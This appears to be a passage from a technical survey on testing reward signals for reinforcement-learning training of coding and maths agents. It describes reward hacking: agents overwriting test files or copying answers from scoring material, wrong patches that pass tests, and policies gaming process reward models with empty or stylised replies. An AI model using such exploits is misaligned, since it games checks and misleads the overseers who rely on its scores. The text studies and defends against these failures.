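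A developer can check software tests by breaking a solution known to be correct and running them again. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes this method for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports in open-source projects. Each task comes with the project's own fix, called the reference patch, and tests that the fix passes. The method slightly changes the reference patch's behaviour and keeps the changed version if it still passes every test. In one case, the reference patch updated two functions that had to stay consistent, but the tests checked the output of only one, so a version that broke the other also passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives two reasons tests miss such errors. Some never run the affected code, and others run it but check the result only superficially.

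Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. The model received the bug report, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and proposed up to three patches per task. Rajan ran 127 of these patches on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked 500-task subset of SWE-bench. At least one patch passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks.

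A patch that passes the tests may be correct. On three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the reference fix or trivially different copies of it. For the other 11, Rajan ran each patch and the reference patch on 6 to 12 further inputs. On all 11, or 22.4 per cent of the 49 tasks, at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference. The first version of the audit counted all 14 tasks, and the resulting figure of 28.5 per cent is still in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

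The rate depends heavily on the attacking model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, averaged 57.8 per cent over three runs. When it could not see any of the reference patch, as in ordinary training, it managed 32.0 per cent, and almost a third of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. A patch can also differ from the reference and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the rates to 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5 with the reference excerpt. The sample is also small. An approximate 95 per cent interval for 11 of 49 tasks runs from 13 to 36 per cent, and all the tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

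These rates measure how many tasks accept a deliberately written wrong patch, not how often agents submit one. Rajan therefore also examined 873 attempts from a public training set, each kept because it passed its tests. In 19.4 per cent of them, the patch behaved differently from the reference fix on a case described in the bug report, and a reviewing model judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes. The share judged wrong was 5.4 per cent in a second training set and 2.3 per cent in a third. No person labelled these cases, and different models reviewing the first set put the share of wrong fixes between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent.

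Running wrong patches gives much stronger evidence that tasks are vulnerable than checking whether agents pass those tasks more often. Across 134 agents and models, success on the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But a task has to be passable before anyone can pass it with a wrong patch, and 28 of the 32 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 passed in any way were also exploitable. In comparisons with random sets of equally passable tasks, the gap was no longer clearly unusual in a single run (p = 0.09) and was significant only when Rajan combined three runs (p = 0.014).

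An agent trying to cheat a checker can also miss faults that are found by mechanically damaging correct outputs and testing whether they still pass. In Terminal-Bench-Science, agents produce scientific results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan made 780 damaged versions of the correct outputs for 40 tasks, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran each through the task's checker. Thirty-five checkers rejected every clearly wrong output, and five accepted at least one. An agent that had up to an hour per task to cheat the checkers had earlier scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five tasks whose checkers accepted a clearly wrong output.

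### Repairs that reject correct work

The obvious way to fix a test suite that accepts a wrong patch is to add a test that the patch fails. When Rajan had a language model write such tests, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result (61.9 per cent) also failed on the reference patch. These tests contained mistakes, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation, so using them as a reward would have penalized correct work.

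A judge model was a poor substitute for running the tests. In one configuration, it judged 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks to be repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Discarding every test that the reference patch failed removed one kind of error, but some of the remaining tests also passed the wrong patch and so did not block it. Rajan relied on the judge in the first version and claimed 9 repairs out of 11, but withdrew that figure in the current version. The current procedure runs each new test on both patches and accepts it only if the reference patch passes and the wrong patch fails. It produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first training set.

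Even a test that meets both conditions can reject a correct solution that differs from the reference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports this problem in SWE-ABS, which strengthens the tests of SWE-bench Verified. An inspection of all 500 tasks found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. After the team revised or removed those tests, the suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. A manual study covered only 100 of the rejected patches, so it is unclear how many of the others were valid alternatives. Where possible, a developer should keep a second correct solution, written independently of the reference, and require every new test to accept it.

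Some of the original tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 of its hard tasks, which found that at least 59.4 per cent had such tests. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan's attacker still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

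### What the agent can write to

Even a well-designed scoring test is useless if the agent can replace it. For the fourth test, the developer therefore lists every file, setting, log and message that the scoring code reads, then checks which of them the agent can alter with the access it has during a run. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that the agent could overwrite the benchmark's test files, although they were in a password-protected archive, and so score 100 per cent without doing any of the work. The developer also marks which items the agent can read. In KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, the correct answers remained in memory that a submitted program could reach.

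An agent that can access scoring material may not exploit it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did so. The tasks involved processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. As in many public benchmarks, some of the scoring material was in folders that the agent could open. Thaman used a separate grader, outside the agent's reach, to recompute the correct results, and fixed rules to search the record of each run for exploits, such as altering the scoring code, copying answers from its files or inventing the results of a skipped step. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

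Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On harder versions of the tasks, which had more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities for exploits, they ranged from 1.2 to 22.3 per cent. The median number of tool calls in successful runs without exploits rose from 12 to 23, so the shortcuts saved more effort. The absence of exploits on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model won't use them on hard ones. Results for one model may not apply to another either. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had an exploit rate of only 0.6 per cent on the standard tasks. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, but that training differed from V3's in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

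Thaman then changed the environment in four ways, first separately and then together.

| Change | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Scoring material removed from the agent's reach | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, strict formats, protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If the four changes had each removed their share of exploits independently, the exploit rate would have fallen to about 1.3 per cent. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 0.8 per cent. Task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, which shows that the changes did not hinder honest work. The small change is weaker evidence that the agents could succeed without exploits, because success would have fallen by only about 6 points even if every run that had used one had failed. The exploit rate fell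 because the agents had fewer opportunities to use exploits, not because they were less inclined to, and Thaman warns that fixed rules may miss new kinds of exploit.

Agents may take a shortcut far more often when it is easier to find. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted known shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and classified 57.1 per cent of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Removing access to the shortcut is therefore more dependable than telling agents not to use it.

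### A process reward model from editing to training

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the same process reward models, which score solutions to mathematics problems, in experiments ranging from simple edits to full training. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success after each step, so they used the last step's score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B identifies the first error, so for that model they used the lowest step score.

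In the first experiment, GPT-4o edited existing solutions. Some edits changed only the wording, length or order of statements within a step, while others introduced a mismatch or a flaw. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
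| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Both models pass the presentation test on these solutions, but their results on the damage test are uneven. The paper is inconsistent about solutions to the wrong question. According to its text, Skywork reliably penalises them and Qwen mostly misses the mismatch, but the averages in the table suggest the opposite. Some small score changes may also be reasonable. In the paper's example of an unfounded assumption, nothing shows that the later steps depend on it, and solutions that already contained errors may have scored too low to drop much further.

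The second experiment used an automated search to find text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search raised the average score the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model gave these solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, but it had little effect on the larger Skywork model and failed against Qwen.

The third experiment used the scores as the only reward. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US school students. With the small Skywork model as the reward, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The abstract combines these two runs when it reports scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 per cent.

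The policy trained on Qwen's scores always replied with the same single sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a model that checks for errors had nothing to penalise. Qwen had resisted the automated search, but scoring one reply with no content, as in the do-nothing test, would probably have revealed the fault before training.

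The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of its gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to new problems from 2025 without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after rephrasing, so the share of the gain that disappeared was

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

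Rephrasing had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only about 0.02 with the larger Skywork model, so the loss of 0.169 probably comes from a style that the policy acquired in training. The presentation test on ordinary solutions could not have detected this style, because they were not yet written in it. A developer should therefore repeat the test during training, on the policy's own output. The other 57 per cent of the gain remained after rephrasing, but so few answers were correct that it was not evidence of better mathematics either.

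One limitation is that the problems were very hard for such a small model. Tiwari and colleagues do not report a comparison run that rewarded correct answers, so any reward might have failed to raise accuracy much. The result still shows that both scores can rise to high levels without any improvement in accuracy.

### The ten-feature job under the four tests

Suppose the developers test their four signals on the version of the application saved after two hours, which has five working features. For the do-nothing test, they run an agent that leaves the starting code unchanged but reports that it has finished. For the presentation test, they rename parts of the code, split every commit in two and reword the agent's notes to sound more confident. For the damage test, they break two features without changing how any screen looks, and save this as one more commit.

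| Version | Working features | Visible tests | Stated percentage | Commits | Hidden suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two hours | 5 | 50% | 50% | 11 | 50% |
| Nothing done | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| New presentation | 5 | 50% | 90% | 22 | 40% |
| Two features broken | 3 | 40% | 50% | 12 | 30% |
| What the agent can write to | – | The tests | The number | The history | A settings file that the suite loads |

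The stated percentage and the number of commits fail the presentation and damage tests, and the agent writes both directly. Changing their wording or format would not fix this, so the developers should not reward either.

The visible tests have three faults that the developers can fix. One test passes on the untouched starting code because it only checks that a page loads. Another misses a broken feature because it checks what the screen shows without using the feature. The agent can also edit the tests, so the software should replace them with a clean copy before each scoring run.

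The hidden suite has faults too, although the agent never sees it. It rejected a working feature after the renaming because one test depended on an internal name that the specification did not require. It also loads a settings file from the agent's project, so the agent could change which tests run. The developers should remove the dependence on the name and supply their own settings file. They should then repeat all four tests and check that the suite accepts two complete applications written by different people.

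After the repairs, the agent can still read the visible tests and write code only to pass them, so the developers can use these tests to monitor progress but should base the reward on the hidden suite.

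## Checking that the signal gives the agent something to learn from

Even if a hidden test suite is accurate and the agent can't tamper with it, scoring it as all or nothing can make it useless for training. If four attempts at the ten-feature job end with three, five, five and one working features, all four score 0. Every group-relative advantage is therefore 0, and the update leaves the policy unchanged.

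### The chance of a mixed group

With a pass-or-fail reward, a group of attempts can change the policy only if it is mixed, meaning that at least one attempt passes and at least one fails. If the current policy passes a task with probability $p$ and the $G$ attempts are independent, all of them pass with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

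$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |

At a success rate of 1 per cent, the agent has to make about 104 attempts for each mixed group of eight, compared with about 8 attempts at 50 per cent. Larger groups don't reduce this number. At the same 1 per cent rate, nearly half of groups of 64 are mixed, but the agent has to make about 135 attempts to get each one.

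The table is symmetrical, so an agent that passes 99 per cent of the time learns as rarely as one that fails 99 per cent of the time. A signal that worked well early in training therefore stops working once the agent has mastered the tasks. A judge model that gives full marks to every decent attempt causes the same problem, even if some of those attempts are better than others.

The developer should calculate the chance of a mixed group separately for each task, because calculating it from the average success rate always overestimates it when tasks differ in difficulty. For example, if the agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half, its average success rate is 50 per cent but no group is mixed.

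DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all attempts have the same reward, as Gupta and Joshi describe. Such groups add nothing to the update, but they make it smaller if the software averages over the whole batch. If half of the groups are mixed, meaning that their attempts don't all have the same reward, the average is half as large as it would be if the other groups were discarded. If the software replaces the discarded groups with mixed ones, each update has the same number of useful groups, but the agent has to make more attempts. A batch of 128 mixed groups of eight takes 1,024 attempts if every group is mixed, and about 13,000 if the success rate is 1 per cent.

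Filtering gets no information from tasks that the agent always fails, and it can make a checker's errors more prominent. Suppose that a task is impossible and the checker accepts 2 per cent of failed attempts. About 15 per cent of groups of eight attempts will then look mixed. Filtering keeps only those groups, and every attempt reinforced in them is a false positive. Before training, a developer should therefore run the current policy several times on each task to count the mixed groups, and examine some of the accepted attempts from tasks that the agent almost never passes.

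### Accurate rankings with small differences

Scores with many possible values seldom tie exactly, but they can be so close together that the agent learns very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate two properties of a reward model. Accuracy here means pairwise accuracy. Reward variance measures how far apart it scores the attempts that the current policy is likely to make:

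$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent attempts by policy $\pi$ at task $x$. For a pass-or-fail reward, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 0.01 at 1 per cent. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

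In the following example, a third of the agent's attempts at the ten-feature job end with two working features, a third with five and a third with eight. The compressed score ranks these three results correctly, but most of its 0-to-1 range covers results the agent never produces. The wide score puts two of the three in the wrong order.

| | True reward | Compressed score | Wide score |
|---|---|---|---|
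| Two features work | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Five features work | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| Eight features work | 0.8 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.06 | 0.00007 | 0.16 |
| Initial gain in true reward | 0.0200 | 0.0007 | 0.0267 |

The last row applies to the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each kind of attempt $a$. Under plain policy-gradient training, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average true reward initially rises at the rate

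$$\sum_a \pi(a)^2\,\big(g(a)-\bar g\big)\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)$$

where $g$ is the true reward, $r$ is the score used for training, and the bars mark their averages under the current policy. The less accurate wide score initially improves the agent 40 times as fast as the compressed score, and a third faster than the true reward itself.

Multiplying the compressed scores by 30 would remove their disadvantage, so variances can be compared only between rewards on the same scale. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also remove it if the scores are exact. But if the scores also vary at random by 0.02, the division enlarges this noise along with the real differences. When seven of eight equally good attempts score 0.90 and one scores 0.91, the higher one gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had been the only attempt to pass.

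Razin and colleagues prove a general limit on the speed of learning. It holds for language models that generate text token by token and convert their internal scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, using exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Let $t_\delta$ be the training time until the average reward on a given task has risen by $\delta$, measured by any reward function, including the true one. Then

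$$t_\delta \ge c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and the outer average runs over the training tasks. The factor $c$ depends on $\delta$, the strength of the penalty, the maximum length of the text and the network's sensitivity to changes in its parameters. If all score differences shrink to a tenth, the variance falls to a hundredth and the minimum time rises by a factor of $100^{1/3}$, or about 4.6. This is only a lower limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

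The limit exists because the gradient depends on how far each likely attempt's reward is from the average. When all these differences are small, the gradient is small too, and the proof shows that it cannot grow quickly during training. A second theorem covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. For any initial policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises much faster. Razin and colleagues stress that this doesn't make accuracy harmful, since reward models of almost any accuracy can lead to fast or slow learning.

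They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using scores from a strong reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all the rewards on the same scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
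|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. One proxy even worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the data. That advantage doesn't last, because training on a proxy makes the true reward level off sooner and may eventually lower it.

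Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in true reward after one pass, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs. A combination of variance and accuracy reached 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation arose partly because the set included a perfectly accurate model designed to have low variance.

Another experiment used four public reward models to train several language models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. A developer therefore has to measure both the variance and the accuracy of a reward model on attempts by the policy that will be trained. Choosing the best of several finished attempts, by contrast, requires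 only an accurate ranking.

### Whether the reward favours better actions now

Variance shows that the scores differ, but not whether the better actions get the higher scores. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two questions in one criterion. They start from how well the learner would perform after one update with a designed reward $R$, then simplify the expression for a basic learner that takes a single policy-gradient step and looks $h$ steps ahead. The result is

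$$I_h(R) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_L}\Big[\mu_T(s)\;\pi_L(a\mid s)\;\big(A_T(s,a)-\bar A_T(s)\big)\;A_{R,h}(s,a)\Big]$$

Each part has a separate role:

- The average runs over the states $s$ and actions $a$ that the learner's present policy $\pi_L$ produces, so a reward in a situation that the learner never reaches counts for nothing.
- $\mu_T(s)$ is how often a good policy, called the target policy, visits the state. Situations that a competent agent would avoid have little weight.
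- $\pi_L(a\mid s)$ is the learner's probability of choosing the action. It appears as an extra factor because the update changes likely actions more than unlikely ones.
- $A_T(s,a)-\bar A_T(s)$ is how much better the action is than the learner's average action in that state. It uses the true reward and assumes that the target policy takes over afterwards.
- $A_{R,h}(s,a)$ is how much more the action earns under the designed reward, within the horizon $h$, than the learner's average action does.

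The last two factors have the same sign when the designed reward favours an action that really is better than the learner's usual choice. With one state and a horizon covering only the immediate reward, the criterion is the formula for the initial gain in the ten-feature example.

Suppose that a coding agent runs a failing test 20 per cent of the time and rewrites the file without looking 80 per cent of the time, and that rewriting is worse by 0.5 in true value. The designed reward gives 1 for running the test and 0 for rewriting. Running the test is then 0.4 better than the learner's average in true value and 0.8 better in designed reward, while rewriting is 0.1 and 0.2 worse. If the state has a weight of 1, the criterion is

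$$0.2^2 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.8^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0256$$

Rewarding the rewrite instead gives an informativeness of −0.0256. A reward given only when the whole job is finished is correct, but its informativeness is 0 if the horizon covers only the immediate reward. Informativeness also depends on how much the agent has already learned. Once the agent runs the test 99 per cent of the time, the informativeness of the original reward falls to about 0.0001, because there is little left to change. Devidze and colleagues therefore recompute the criterion and redesign the reward as the agent improves.

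The criterion covers only the next update, so a high value doesn't guarantee a good final policy. An agent rewarded for running tests could learn to run them endlessly, so Devidze and colleagues separately require that the target policy remain optimal under the designed reward. They also need to know the true reward and the target policy, which is realistic for the navigation tasks in their experiments but rarely for software projects. A rough substitute is to restart a coding agent several times from the same half-finished state and check whether higher-scoring actions lead to success more often.

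### Score gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report an apparent exception to the principle that an agent can learn only from a signal that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1.

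A coin-toss reward has a Youden's J of 0 and no mutual information with correctness. The high share of correct answers among the rewarded responses cannot explain the gain either. If most rewarded responses are correct, most penalised ones are too, and because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, the average advantage of a correct answer is zero.

Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at every reward probability tested from 0.001 to 0.7, though the probability affected how quickly it rose. When the probability was 0, the model did not change, as the formula for mixed groups predicts.

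The effect depended heavily on the model and the benchmark. Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo models little and made some of them worse. On AIME 2025, which consists of competition problems written after the models' training data was collected, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### Clipping, contamination or model strength

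Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token's probability can rise from 0.60 to 0.72, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Clipping may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, even if the rewards are random.

One such tendency in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its responses contained code. These were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. Making the untrained model begin each response by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points, so writing code more often could by itself account for much of the gain.

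The evidence that clipping causes this change is less consistent. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, they did not reproduce the steady gain, and results varied by chance from run to run. In a revised abstract of February 2026, they endorse the clipping explanation and say the gains do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite with a similar set-up. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part pushes in both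 directions and averages out over many updates, but even a small bias in one direction can accumulate.

Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which models saw the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

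A low starting score could also make training look more effective than it was. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the usual test set-up underestimates the untrained model, because accuracy drops sharply under the official chat format, which the model had not learned to use. The paper also found only marginal gains in the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B already trained to follow instructions. Shao's team reports in a post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. If this figure is in percentage points, changing the prompt raised the score almost as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least outperform the original model when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

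Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, the strength of the model. If a group of $G$ responses contains $n$ correct ones, the advantage that correct responses should receive in total, but on average lose under random rewards, is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. They conclude that strong models suffer less from random rewards and are more likely to improve. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, and in every case random rewards lose the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given. The formula helps explain why results fluctuate less in strong models, but not why accuracy should rise.

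Their experiments give better support. A stronger Llama model, trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, improved under random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much, but two stronger models still improved. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one model. The results are weaker evidence against contamination, because the stronger Llama model's base and teacher models also showed signs of contamination on MATH-500.

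### The same random rewards with different learners

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems to avoid memorised benchmark answers. They studied two versions of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have published versions saved throughout its training. The first, from the end of general pre-training, was right 2.5 per cent of the time. The second was right 13.5 per cent of the time and came from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later phase that uses more carefully selected and task-focused text.

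Mao and colleagues had each version write a set of responses, assigned random rewards to them, and trained both versions on both sets. For each set, the two versions therefore saw the same text and rewards. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over 16 runs.

| Source of the responses | Gain of the earlier version | Gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
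| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Both learners gained more from the later version's responses, so the quality of the responses may matter, as Chen and colleagues propose. But the later version also gained more than the other learner from the same responses, which their account cannot explain. Mao and colleagues conclude that some models have abilities they do not yet use reliably, and that training can bring these out without information about which answers are correct.

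Another experiment replaced the problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs on another mid-training version of the model. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent in all runs. The instruction contained no problem or answer, so it probably led the model to produce a style of response that training could then strengthen.

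The gains from correct and random rewards also appeared at different points in the model's development. Early in pre-training, neither kind of reward improved accuracy by more than about half a point on average. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. Just after mid-training began, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. This gain did not last. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

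These results rule out memorised answers as the only cause of such gains, but contamination may still explain much of the original result on MATH-500. Gains on new problems could also depend on familiarity with the type of problem, which mid-training may have increased. The rewards in these experiments contain no information about correctness, but picking the best of 32 runs by test score does use such information. The average scores are therefore a fairer measure of what random rewards can do than the highest scores.

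Results on clipping conflict, so it is still unclear how random rewards produce their effect. There is stronger evidence that they mostly change how a model uses abilities it already has, and that a low starting score exaggerates the effect.

### Controls for a claimed gain

A rise in accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. To attribute the gain to the reward, the developer needs comparisons that rule out other explanations.

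| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Training with the same rewards shuffled within each group | A gain that almost any update would produce |
| Training with a reward for answer format alone | A gain from readable answers |
| The untrained model with a better prompt and worked examples | A starting score that was too low |
| Newly generated problems, or ones written after the model's training data | Memorised answers |
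| A model from another family | A peculiarity of one model |
| Several runs, reported by their average final score | A lucky run or a well-chosen stopping point |

Shuffling the real rewards among the attempts in a group is a closer control than assigning rewards by coin toss. If an agent passes 1 per cent of the time, only 7.7 per cent of its groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures under the real reward. A fair coin makes 99.2 per cent of groups look mixed in this way, which causes many more updates. Shuffling keeps the number of mixed groups and the size of the advantages the same at that stage of training, and removes only the link between reward and quality.

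The part of the gain due to the signal is the real run's gain minus the control run's. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, this is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points. With 500 problems, and treating the two scores as independent samples, an approximate 95 per cent interval is 2 to 13 points, which doesn't account for differences between training runs. The control matters less on new problems if random rewards add little there, as on AIME 2025, but the developer can find this out only by running the control.

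Few published studies test a second family of models. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and several of the main results came from a single run. For a coding agent, the equivalent tests would use projects absent from the model's training data and compare the trained agent with the original one under equally good instructions. A single control run may not be enough. The mid-training version of OLMo-2 gained an average of 26.8 points across eight runs, but most of the gain came from four of them, which ended at 59.0 to 77.5 per cent.

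## Predicting what training on an imperfect signal will do

The tests described so far use attempts by an existing agent. Training on the signal changes the agent's behaviour, so a signal that was accurate before training may be wrong about the new behaviour. Mathematical results show how little anyone can guarantee before training, and experiments with deliberately faulty checkers show which faults do the most damage.

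### Why almost every proxy can mislead

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true objective. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is the number of clean rooms. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable. Two policies with different proxy scores differ by at least one counted room, and the kitchen can offset at most one room, so the policy with the higher proxy score at worst ties on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

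The first proxy also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores lower on the proxy (0.5) but higher on the true reward (1.5).

The reason is that expected return is linear in visit counts:

$$\text{return}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

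Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The reward function fixes the weights, so the policy affects the return only through these counts. For the robot, the counts are the probabilities of cleaning each room. The true reward gives all three rooms a weight of 1, while the proxy gives the kitchen 0 and the other two rooms 1. Cleaning the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often therefore raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.1.

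For any two linear functions, some small change likewise raises one and lowers the other, unless one is constant or both rank everything identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, small changes to a policy's action probabilities can move the visit counts in every possible direction. So if a non-constant proxy never rises when the true reward falls, it must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

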